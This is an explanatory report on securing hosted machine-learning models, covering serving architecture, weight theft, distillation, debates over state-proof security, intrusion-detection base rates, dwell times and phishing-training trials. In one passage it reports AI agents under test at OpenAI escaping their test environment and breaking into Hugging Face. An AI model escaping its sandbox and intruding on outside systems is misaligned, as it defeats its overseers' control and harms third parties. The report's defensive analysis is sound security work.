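# Server breaches and the security of hosted machine-learning models: intrusion, supply-chain backdoors and side channels

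## What a hosted model is and what its security rests on

A hosted model is a trained machine-learning model that runs on a server and answers requests sent over a network. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, as do many of the image generators and coding tools built into other products. Users never hold a copy of the model, because the server does the computation and sends back only the answer. Protecting a hosted model is therefore mostly a matter of ordinary computer security, which means securing the server (the host), its operating system and drivers, the software that serves the model, and the accounts of the people who run these systems.

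The model itself consists of an architecture, which is the layout of the computation, and weights, which are the numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies the weights and knows the architecture can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, argues that the weights are the part most worth guarding because they are the product of expensive computing, data and research. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The architecture is harder to keep secret because it is a small piece of information that many employees must know, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

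All that money produces a file, and not a huge one. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) calculates that the 70 billion parameters of an openly released Meta model take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each, which fits on a large memory stick. Rounding each number to half a byte shrinks the file to 35 GB. The largest models are bigger but can still be copied. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives the download size of a 2.8-trillion-parameter Chinese model as 1.56 TB. Over a steady one-gigabit connection, the 140 GB file would take about 19 minutes to move and the 1.56 TB file about three and a half hours. RAND considers size helpful to the defender because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a stolen password, and egress limits (caps on how much data can leave) make use of that size.

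### One request, from the gateway to the reply

The large AI companies do not publish their serving systems in full, but the main parts are probably similar to those of vLLM, a widely used and publicly documented open-source program for serving language models.

A request first reaches a gateway, the provider's public address. *Life of an inference request (vLLM V1)* (Yucesoy and Li, 2025) describes how customers of Ubicloud, a cloud company that runs many copies of vLLM, send prompts to one endpoint, which picks the copy that will answer. A gateway can also check the customer's credential, limit how many requests each customer sends, and keep logs. vLLM's *Security* page warns that the program's own key check covers only some of its functions, and advises operators to put a separate gateway in front that lets through only requests for functions meant for the public.

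The serving software sits behind the gateway, and vLLM's *Architecture Overview* divides it into several processes. An API server receives the request and converts the text into tokens. A scheduler then decides which requests to advance at each step, and it can combine several in the same step. In an example from Yucesoy and Li, there are three requests of 3, 5 and 12 tokens and room for 10 tokens per step, so the scheduler can take all of the first two requests and 2 tokens of the third, and run them through the model together. The memory of one process can therefore hold the prompts of unrelated customers at the same time. This makes serving faster, but it also means that a breach of that process exposes many people's text.

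GPUs do the large matrix multiplications that the model requires. One worker process per GPU loads the weights into that GPU's memory and keeps them there. Each pass through the weights produces one new token for every request whose prompt has already been processed. The intermediate results stay in GPU memory so that the next pass can reuse them. The API server turns the new tokens back into text and streams it to the user.

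All of these processes run on top of a GPU driver and an operating system. Clouds usually add a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Without special hardware, the security of each layer depends on the layers beneath it, and an intruder who controls the operating system can read a program's memory.

Large models also run across several machines. vLLM's documentation gives the example of a 405-billion-parameter model with about 810 GB of weights, split across 16 GPUs at roughly 50 GB each. Servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so this model would occupy two servers connected by a network. vLLM does not protect traffic on that network by default. For speed, its underlying framework sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections without authenticating them. The documentation advises isolating the network instead, so an intruder who reaches it faces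 few further checks.

### Why control of the host usually means control of the model

Companies commonly encrypt weights in storage, which protects against someone who steals a disk or finds a stray backup. It does much less against someone who controls the running host, because the server has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that the model's multiplications need the actual values of the weights and inputs, and yield the actual outputs. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but the white paper describes it as too immature for the scale and speed that AI services require.

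Once it has done so, anyone with full control of the machine can in principle read them. Cohere's *Security Model*, which documents a service that this AI company sells, states that without confidential computing (running code in hardware-protected memory that the host's administrator cannot read), the firm that supplies the computers "can read anything in host memory".

An intruder may not need access to the host to steal a model's weights. Cloud customers usually keep the decryption key in a key management service, which never hands out the key and only decrypts for accounts with permission. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at the cloud provider. That account can find the encrypted weights and change who has permission to decrypt them. The attacker can therefore get the weights without breaking the encryption, so their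 security depends on the owner keeping control of the account.

Breaking into a server does not always give an intruder the whole model. An intruder with few privileges on a host does not control it, and when a model is split across several servers, each server's GPU memory holds only a share of the weights. But a server that loads the model must be able to fetch its weights, so an intruder who fully controls even one server has a good chance of reaching the rest.

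### The four things an intruder can gain

Intruders who breach a hosted model can gain very different things, and each requires a different kind of access.

**Free use of the hardware** requires the least access. An intruder needs only the ability to run a program on the host, or a working credential for a model that someone else pays for. Wiz, a cloud-security company, put decoy AI servers on the internet and described the attacks on them in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. Intruders installed cryptocurrency-mining software, and some looked for keys to commercial models and checked which models those keys gave access to. One kind of decoy was a proxy, a program that forwards requests to several AI companies and may hold a key for each, so a single break-in could give an intruder access to paid accounts at all of them. Decoys on the open internet mostly attract opportunists,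 so these results are weak evidence about a patient thief who wants a particular company's weights.

To obtain **prompts and other data passing through**, an intruder needs access to any one point where the text is readable: the gateway, the serving software, the host's memory, or the logs. Access to the weights is not necessary. Logs are a particular risk because they remain after the request is finished. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists logging by the application among the leaks that hardware-protected memory does not stop. If a service looks up customers' documents or stores earlier prompts for reuse, the intruder can also read material from before the break-in.

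**Altering the model** requires write access to the stored weights, the serving software, or the process that delivers either one to the host. The intruder doesn't need to send a large file out of the network, so a cap on outgoing data would not help. Comparing the stored weights with a known good copy would catch a crude replacement, but not a change to the serving software that edits prompts or replies as they pass through. An intruder with full control of the host could also falsify the comparison.

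**Copying the weights** requires read access to the whole set in usable form and a way to get it out. An intruder can take the file from storage, together with the right to decrypt it, or collect the weights from the memory of the machines that run them. A company can replace a leaked password or restore an altered model, but it cannot recall a copy, and whoever holds one can run it without the filters and monitoring that surround the original. An intruder may also find the weights outside the serving host. RAND considers five environments in which a company must protect a model: training, research, internal use, public service, and installation at another organisation. Its list of attack routes includes "additional (less secure) copies" of sensitive data.

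Full control of the host brings the first three at once, and often the fourth.

### A company's own servers and a rented cloud

A company that runs a model in its own data centre is responsible for every layer. In a cloud, the provider takes over some layers, and the number depends on what the customer rents. A customer who rents machines installs the serving software and supplies the model, while a customer of a managed service only sends requests to a model that the provider runs.

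| Layer | Own data centre | Rented machines | Managed model service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building and physical servers | Company | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Company | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Operating system inside the virtual machine, its patches and firewall settings | Company | Company | Cloud provider |
| Serving software and stored weights | Company | Company | Cloud provider |
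| The company's own accounts, access rights and data | Company | Company | Company |

The table follows the cloud companies' own accounts. AWS's *Security* page makes AWS responsible for the host operating system, the hypervisor and the buildings, while another AWS guide leaves the operating system inside the virtual machine, its patches and its firewall settings to the customer. Microsoft takes responsibility for securing the infrastructure and model hosting in its AI services. In every arrangement, customers remain responsible for their data, accounts and access management, the last row of the table, which is where an attacker with a stolen password would strike.

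Whether renting is safer depends on who is renting. RAND judges that organisations gain a range of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and that those with modest security budgets should rely on existing products, since home-made ones are likely to introduce new flaws. That seems right for most companies. But a rented model's security also depends on the cloud provider's staff and systems, and on the control plane, the set of administrative interfaces through which someone with the right account can copy, reconfigure or shut down a machine without logging in to it.

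Renting can also mean sharing a machine with other customers. Wiz studied several AI service providers and found that they tend to run customers' models in containers, with several customers on the same GPU. Containers separate programs that share one operating system, but they are a weaker barrier than virtual machines. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* describes a flaw in NVIDIA's software for running containers on GPUs. Wiz researchers showed in 2025 that it let a malicious container take over the whole host. From there, one customer could have stolen or altered the models and data of every other customer on that hardware. NVIDIA released a patch. Wiz also reached customer data at two cloud services, Replicate and DigitalOcean, through similar flaws. These were demonstrations by researchers rather than thefts, but such flaws recur often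 enough that Wiz recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, to containers.

### Three routes in, and copying that needs no break-in

RAND lists 38 ways to go after a model's weights, including bribery and armed break-ins. Most of the technical ones fall under three routes.

Intrusion means getting into a machine or account, for instance with a stolen credential or through a software flaw, and then spreading towards the host. A supply-chain attack reaches the host inside something that the company installs itself, such as a tampered software package or model file. A side-channel attack picks up information that leaks through timing, power use, radio emissions or shared hardware, without access to the data itself. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about how feasible ordinary digital attacks are, but disagreed widely about side channels.

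People often use "stealing a model" to mean distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation involves none of these routes. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the developer queries a proprietary model millions of times through its public interface and builds a dataset from the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on the practice. According to CyberScoop, it names six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and describes millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024. Just Security reports that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

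Those accounts broke the rules of the service, but their requests came through the gateway like any others, and the server worked as designed. The weights stayed on the server. The copier gets a different model that imitates some of the original's abilities, and still has to pay to train it. Patching the host or encrypting its memory does not prevent this kind of copying. The useful defences are at the gateway, where the owner can check who opens accounts, limit how much each account can use the model, and look for patterns across many accounts.

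## Four views on whether hosted models can be kept secure

Limits at the gateway can slow distillation, but they don't protect a server that an intruder already controls. People who work on server security disagree about how far a company can solve that problem. Some expect a determined state to get in whatever the company does. Others think that a company can defend its weights if it spends enough, that most of the danger comes from ordinary carelessness, or that the right hardware makes a breached host much less harmful. The four views are about somewhat different questions, and several of the people below hold parts of more than one.

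### A determined state will get in

One view is that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that the protection would slow research too much to be worth having. Few people defend this view in full. Its best statement is in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an early 2025 essay by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who calls the view reasonable but rejects it.

Part of the case is that attackers need to succeed only once and can choose among many routes, and that states can spend enormous sums on an attack. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. An AI company has a harder job in some ways because its software and hardware come from many suppliers and change constantly.

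The rest of the case is that strict security would slow research. Limiting access to the weights makes it harder for employees without access to contribute, and dividing up knowledge of a company's algorithms means fewer people look at each problem. Brundage judged that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival, so a measure that halved the pace of research would be untenable. Requiring security clearances for everyone would not work either, because American AI companies depend on so many non-citizens.

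Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, accepts much of this. According to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* (August 2026), he said that stopping states from stealing weights would take "extreme" measures, which he thought incompatible in the near term with developing AI at high speed. He gave another reason for doubt in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. If ten companies have similarly capable models and only three make theft impossible, a state can still steal from one of the other seven, so the three have made the world very little safer. Protection against sabotage is more useful when only some companies have it, because if an attacker plants backdoors at seven companies, the three clean models are very valuable. Karnofsky, who says he is not a security expert, was therefore considering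 shifting emphasis from secrecy towards integrity, meaning assurance that nobody has tampered with the model.

This argument depends on the ten models being about equally good. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of AI companies, argues that the most capable and dangerous models probably run inside the companies, out of public view. If one company has an internal model well ahead of the rest, a thief can't steal an equivalent from another company.

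Two well-known investors share the premise that American AI companies leak. Fortune (2024) reported that Marc Andreessen called them the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese". He reasoned that if AI were comparable to the atomic bomb, the government would have to nationalise OpenAI. *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a summary of his co-founder's views published by their investment firm, a16z, calls secrecy at Google and OpenAI a delusion because they employ so many Chinese nationals. Nationality is poor evidence of theft, and employees mostly carry ideas in their heads, not terabytes of weights. But the premise matters for policy, because keeping a model closed achieves less if rivals will get it anyway. Pablo Chavez, a former Google Cloud policy executive, described the debate as it stood in July 2024, when Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for tighter control and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for open-source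 collaboration.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security staff at AI companies assume the Chinese state has probably already penetrated their companies' networks. Their belief is notable, although Kokotajlo's account is second-hand and an intruder on a company's network does not necessarily have its model weights.

The claim about how much security slows research looks less absolute than it did in early 2025. Transformer reports that in August 2026 OpenAI delayed a model called Astra, tightened its security controls and paused some internal use. Dean Ball, who had joined the company, said that some of these decisions slowed internal development but were still right. Delaying one model is much less drastic than halving the pace of research, but it shows that a company in a close race will sometimes accept a slowdown.

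### Weights can be defended at a price

Brundage answers the pessimists by proposing to defend fewer things. He expects most algorithmic secrets to get out, because a person can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) have since similarly noted, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, that such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people, and that a short conversation can give some of it away. Weights, by contrast, are a file, and Brundage wants to protect that file very well, but only for the models that warrant it.

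Brundage relies on two properties of weights. One is their size, which makes limits on outgoing data useful. He would also restrict the kinds of data that a data centre's connections carry. If an intruder could get only 10 GB a day past these controls, copying the 1.56 TB model from the previous section would take 156 days. However, it is difficult to tell stolen data apart from the replies that the service has to send.

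The other property is that almost nobody needs the file itself. Customers already manage without a copy, and most researchers inside the company could do the same. The RAND report on weight security, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, also favours cutting access. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), its lead author explains why with the example of 50 employees who can read the weights, each of whom the company is 98% sure would never leak them. If the risks are independent, the chance that none leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With five such employees it would be about 90%. Nevo doubts that any chief executive has 50 employees who deserve that much confidence.

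Brundage also points out that people do manage to protect some dangerous or valuable things. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York. The private keys at the root of internet encryption would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners keep them safe while billions of people rely on them. He argues that attackers mostly get in through faulty software or deceived staff, so the aim should be to keep weights in something more like a deep vault with a few well-understood openings. But weights are harder to protect than root keys, because a root key can stay in a sealed device and be used only occasionally, while every group of servers that answers requests has to hold a working copy of the weights.

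Brundage's test of success is that stealing a model should cost much more than recreating it. This is more modest than making theft impossible, but the cost of theft has to rise as training gets more expensive. He expects training runs to cost more than Stuxnet did, and uses this to show that weights are worth protecting. It also means that a state could spend a billion dollars on stealing a model and still spend less than it would on training one.

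One objection is that distillation gets around these defenses by training a copy on the model's outputs. Brundage replies that the copies he had seen were weaker than the best originals, and that an attacker will sometimes want the real weights. That seems right, though it implies that weight security protects only part of a company's lead.

Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that protection against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He agrees with the pessimists that advanced states can compromise almost any target. But a state that uses a secret software flaw risks exposing it, and may then have to spend millions on finding another. States therefore have to choose their targets, and making attacks more expensive helps a defender even without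 perfect security. Ladish's main worry is incentives, because a company that spent a third of its budget on security would fall behind those that didn't.

For that reason most people on this side want the cost shared. Brundage wants governments to fund research and companies to publish what works. In a proposal for IFP, an American think tank, Nevo calls for a national sprint to RAND's highest security level. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators, working on a standard for that level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. They say that such standards should be "productivity-optimised", which directly answers the complaint about speed. Others put more weight on the threat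 than on the cost. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner complains that AI companies compare their security with that of start-ups when they should compare it with that of defence projects. *After Mythos*, a 2026 policy paper from IAPS, calls for protection in proportion to the risk to national security.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a less demanding starting point. Companies would list their internal models, find those that pose more risk than their best public model, and put the strictest controls around those first. They would also ask staff which restrictions they could accept. This seems the most practical version of the view, since it doesn't require a whole company to work under the tightest security.

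### Most losses come from ordinary failures

Security engineers have long made fun of their colleagues' interest in exotic attackers. *This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014), a humorous column by a Microsoft researcher, divides all adversaries into Mossad and not-Mossad, in a passage reprinted in Schneier's *Mickens on Security* (2015). A good password and some caution with email will probably be enough against not-Mossad, but nothing will work against Mossad. The joke gives some support to the pessimists, but its practical advice is to get the basics right, because that is where effort helps.

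*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) applies this attitude to a case that many people took as a sign of something new. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Marius Horatau, a security engineer, attributes the breach mainly to bad design. OpenAI had separated the agents from one another but let all of them reach one shared service that was connected to the internet, and many of them used the same credential. Staff correctly traced an early alarm but let the test continue. The clean-up after the first compromise left behind material that made a second one possible. Engineers have known for decades that sandboxes fail, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Horatau concludes that what OpenAI reported as its agents' capability resulted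 from both the agents and a weak environment.

It is only one incident, and it mostly concerns a test environment rather than servers that answer customers. The agents also found flaws that nobody had reported, and a better-managed network would have made those flaws less useful but would not have removed them. Still, other cases look similar. Ladish describes how Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, took source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from NVIDIA by tricking people into giving them access, without using any secret software flaws. Transformer lists several recent failures at AI organisations, including misconfigured test environments and a weakness that researchers reported in May 2026 and the companies left unfixed. States can use ordinary failures too. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report in which a former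 OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that would have let a state steal weights. Someone had already raised one of them on the company's internal chat, but nobody had fixed it.

This view's main weakness is that it rests on the losses people know about. Ladish says that victims never detect most attacks by states, and supports this by comparing leaked lists of the NSA's targets with the breaches that became public, where most of those targets never appeared. Known losses may come mostly from careless mistakes because carelessness causes most losses, or because careful thieves go undetected.

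### The host should not have to be trusted

The first three positions assume that whoever controls the host can read the model. Supporters of confidential computing want to prevent this. The model's owner releases the decryption key to the protected memory only after receiving an attestation, which is a signed hardware report on the software running there. An intruder who takes over the operating system could still shut the model down, but should not be able to copy its weights from memory.

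The engineers who design hardware-isolated systems give the clearest reasons for using them. The basic reason is Cohere's warning about ordinary servers, quoted in the previous section. The white paper from Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes how to run a model without that exposure. The strongest argument is that hardware isolation reduces the number of components that must be secure. The owner can worry less about the operating system and the hypervisor and concentrate on the chip, the software inside the protected area and the accounts that control the keys.

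A customer may want the same protection against the company that runs the model. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive thinks personal agents should have a fully private mode, in which neither Meta nor any other provider could see a user's information. Zuckerberg was talking about personal data rather than model weights, and stating a goal rather than a method, but a similar principle applies. Making a provider unable to see the information is stronger protection than a promise not to look.

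Brundage likes the idea, but in early 2025 he wrote that the available features could not handle weights of the size companies use in production, and that nobody had tested them enough to rely on them against serious attackers.

### Where the views are compatible

These views are largely compatible. Brundage's two priorities for urgent investment are confidential computing and a set of openly published designs that let staff use a model without copying it. Ladish agrees with the pessimists about what states can do but still calls the problem solvable. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, agrees with Karnofsky that security slows companies down, and concludes that they should accept more delay. Even someone sure that the best state hackers will get in has a reason to fix exposed servers, because criminals use them too.

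The real conflicts are over money and time. Karnofsky and Brundage could agree on every measure that state-proof security requires and still disagree about whether to pay for it now. A security team that spends a year on shielded hardware has less time for replacing old credentials. Some of these disputes come down to values, such as how much a country should give up to stay ahead of a rival. Many others depend on facts:

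1. Do intrusion detection and staff training stop breaches? If ordinary failures cause most losses, ordinary defences should visibly reduce them.
2. What have intruders taken from companies that host models? Confirmed thefts of weights would count for more than any number of stolen passwords, though undetected thefts limit what the record can settle.
3. Do AI-driven intruders change the balance? Ladish's argument assumes that attacks are expensive enough for states to ration them, and cheap automated attacks would weaken it.
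4. How easily do malicious packages and model files reach the server? Egress limits are no help against hostile code on its way in.
5. Can anyone find a backdoor inside a model's weights? Karnofsky's case for integrity is much stronger if a company can show that its model is clean.
6. What do side channels and memory faults expose on real GPU servers? If the answer is very little, then companies can reasonably leave them until the basics are in order.
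7. Does hardware isolation protect a model when the host is already in an intruder's hands, and at the scale of the largest models?
8. What would it take to keep weights from a state-backed thief, and how much would it slow a company down?

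## Whether intrusion detection and staff training stop breaches

Companies commonly rely on intrusion detection software and security training for staff, but neither reliably stops breaches. Half of known intruders now stay for two weeks or less, but a thief can copy a model's weights in hours. The best trials of staff training have found small benefits or none, and some simpler measures did better in the same trials.

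### Why most alarms are false

An intrusion detection system reads records of activity, such as logins and network connections, and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the two main kinds. One, signature-based detection, compares activity with a list of known attack patterns. It spots familiar attacks well but tends to miss new ones, and the list needs continual updating. Attackers can also study a commercial product's signatures and change their methods to avoid matching them.

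Anomaly-based detection learns what is normal for a user or machine and flags anything unusual. It can catch a new kind of attack, or a thief who uses an employee's real password in an odd way. But it also flags unusual things people do for innocent reasons, and a patient intruder can gradually train the system to treat hostile activity as normal.

Both kinds suffer from the base-rate problem. Attacks are so rare among all the events on a network that even a tiny error rate on harmless events produces far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a company records a million events a day, and 10 of them are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That gives 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

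9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

An analyst who spent five minutes on each alarm would need 84 hours to review one day's alarms. The table shows how changing the detector affects this example.

| Hostile events caught | Harmless events flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
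| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.001% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Catching every attack barely helps. Cutting false alarms helps enormously, even if the detector then misses half of the attacks.

Axelsson imagined a small site with one security officer, a million log records a day and two intrusions that leave ten records each. If a detector caught every intrusion but also flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. He expected people to stop paying attention well before alarms became that unreliable. Nobody had tested this on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm when half of its warnings are false.

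In the tests available at the time, the best signature-based detectors came close to the false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson wanted, while the anomaly-based ones raised at least ten times too many false alarms. Signature-based detectors also did much worse on attacks they had not seen before. Those results are too old to use for judging the accuracy of current products, but the arithmetic still holds. Axelsson had only guessed how often attacks occur, and he thought it would take as much work to prove that detectors could never be good enough as to prove that they could.

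The calculation also treats every event separately, but real defenders can do better because an intruder usually leaves several traces. Suppose the company in the example ran two such detectors and raised an alarm only when both flagged the same event. If their errors were independent, it would get about 8 true alarms and 1 false alarm a day. In practice the errors overlap, since a software update can trigger both detectors. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* instead proposes waiting-time policies, under which a company doesn't act on every alarm as it arrives, though waiting gives a real intruder more time.

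Servers that host models may be easier to monitor than office computers. A server that runs the same few programs all day has a narrow range of normal behaviour, so an anomaly detector should raise fewer false alarms.

Canary tokens, which are planted fake secrets, largely avoid the base-rate problem. Honest employees have no reason to use a fake password, so nearly every alarm is worth investigating even if attacks are rare. But a token detects only intruders who use it, and someone who already knows where the weights are may never touch it. This argument is based on reasoning rather than a measured drop in breaches, though the next section discusses a canary study by the security company Dragos.

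### How long intruders go unnoticed

If detection is improving, dwell time, the period between an intrusion and its detection, should fall. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, gives a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median is still far below its 2015 level of 146 days, a figure given in Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*.

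Victims also found intruders themselves more often, in 52% of cases in 2025, up from 43% in 2024, while 34% learned of the breach from an outside organisation. According to longform.social, the median time to detection was nine days when victims found the intruder themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them.

Spies stay much longer, with a median of 122 days in espionage cases. Mandiant attributes last year's rise in the overall median largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers. Such intruders often hide in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and VPN equipment, which usually lack standard monitoring software. Kutscher describes malware called BRICKSTORM that went unnoticed for nearly 400 days in some networks. Companies commonly delete their logs after 90 days, which leaves them no way to find out how such an intruder got in.

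Even nine days is slow for a hosted model, because a thief with a fast connection could copy the 1.56 TB model from the first section in hours. Detection is much more useful when a company also limits outgoing data. Under the 10 GB daily cap from the previous section, a thief discovered after 14 days would have at most 140 GB, or 9% of the file. A spy who copied data throughout a 122-day stay could have 78% of it, and one who stayed for 400 days could have all of it. The limit therefore gives the company more time to detect a theft, but it may need several months to detect one by a state.

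The fall since 2015 probably overstates how much detection has improved. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand payment, so a rise in ransomware lowers the median even if defenders get no better at finding intruders. Mandiant's figures also come from its own cases, and the mix of clients and attackers changes from year to year. The figures leave out intruders nobody has found, so better detection can raise the median. For example, a company that discovers a spy after 400 days pushes the median up, though the same spy would not have affected it if he had never been found.

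One criminal group often breaks in and then hands access to another, which steals data or installs ransomware. The median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher therefore advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. That advice seems right, but it makes the base-rate problem worse. Nobody can investigate an alarm in 22 seconds, so the software would have to cut off the suspicious machine automatically, and a system with 1,000 false alarms a day would cut off many machines that had not been compromised. Better automatic sorting of alarms would help, and the section on AI-driven intruders describes how Hugging Face used AI for detection.

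### How intruders get in

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report covers a much larger sample, from November 2024 to October 2025. Security Point Break (2026) counts more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of them, up from 20% a year earlier, while stolen or misused credentials accounted for 13%. Credentials lost the top position for the first time in the report's 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Exploited flaws have a similar share in Mandiant's sample, 32%, but they have led its list for six years in a row.

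The fall is weak evidence that passwords matter much less than they did. Part of it occurred because Verizon began to count pretexting (tricking someone with an invented story) separately. The 13% also covers only the first step of a breach. Passwork, a company that sells password-management software, reports that credential abuse appeared at some stage in 39% of the breaches. For a hosted model, the later steps can matter most, since an intruder who enters through a software flaw may still need an administrator's account to decrypt the weights.

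Faster patching would help only up to a point. Organisations patched more in 2025 and still fell behind the attackers. Mandiant estimates that attackers began exploiting flaws, on average, seven days before a patch existed. When no patch exists, a company depends on limiting what an intruder can reach after getting in.

Among Mandiant's clients, email phishing started 22% of intrusions in 2022 but only 6% in 2025. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee or a help desk into giving access, reached 11% and became the second most common route. This shift matters for staff training because the main trials all tested email.

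Verizon's sample is also limited. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, it combines Verizon's own data with material from incident responders, police and industry, so a change in contributors could change the percentages. The shares also cover only breaches whose entry route investigators could establish. Long espionage cases are the most likely to be missing, because the relevant logs may be gone. Both reports cover organisations in general, so the shares may be quite different for companies that host models.

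### Trials of phishing training

Most phishing exercises use embedded training, in which a company sends its staff fake phishing emails and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent test of this method. It studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight monthly campaigns in 2023. The hospital system assigned staff at random to five groups of about 3,950. Four groups saw different kinds of training page when they clicked, while the control group saw only an error message.

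Training reduced the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points on average. The wording of the phishing email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once, including many who had avoided several earlier emails.

Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between how recently hospital staff had taken their annual security course and how likely they were to click on a phishing link. This comparison is weaker than the randomised one because everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group.

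Embedded training probably did so little because few people read it. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and people finished the material in only 24% of cases. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than those who received one and didn't finish. The lessons may have helped, or conscientious people may have been more likely to finish them. People who completed more of the static pages failed more often.

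An earlier trial had even worse results. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight fake phishing emails. Half of the staff, chosen at random, saw a voluntary training page after falling for one. That half went on to click 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the half without training. They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, 27% more often. The page may have given them false reassurance, as 43% of those who remembered it in a follow-up survey said it had made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

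A later and smaller trial by some of the same researchers, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit from training. But Ho and colleagues report that training did no better than emails warning people of consequences if they failed again. The benefit may come from being reminded that phishing exists, in which case a company could send reminders instead of training staff.

Supporters of training reply that these trials tested a weak version of it. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) studied mandatory training that staff had to finish before returning to their normal work. It covered about 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group during 2024. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year. New employees caused about a quarter of the failures during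 hiring periods, although they made up less than a tenth of the workforce.

This is the best case for training among these studies, but the study had no untrained comparison group. The emails varied widely in difficulty, from one that fooled 36% of its recipients to two that fooled nobody. Tóth and colleagues also point out that about 70% of people who failed once never failed again, but chance alone could produce a figure that high. If every employee had a 5.1% chance of failing each of ten emails, the average rate in the study, about 78% of those who ever failed would do so only once, even with no training.

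KnowBe4 (2026), a company that sells training, reports a far larger effect: a 79% drop in susceptibility after a year. Its data cover 14.8 million users at 64,000 organisations but include no control group, so changes in the test emails and the workforce over the year could have contributed to the drop. Staff may also learn to recognise the vendor's tests without getting better at spotting real attacks.

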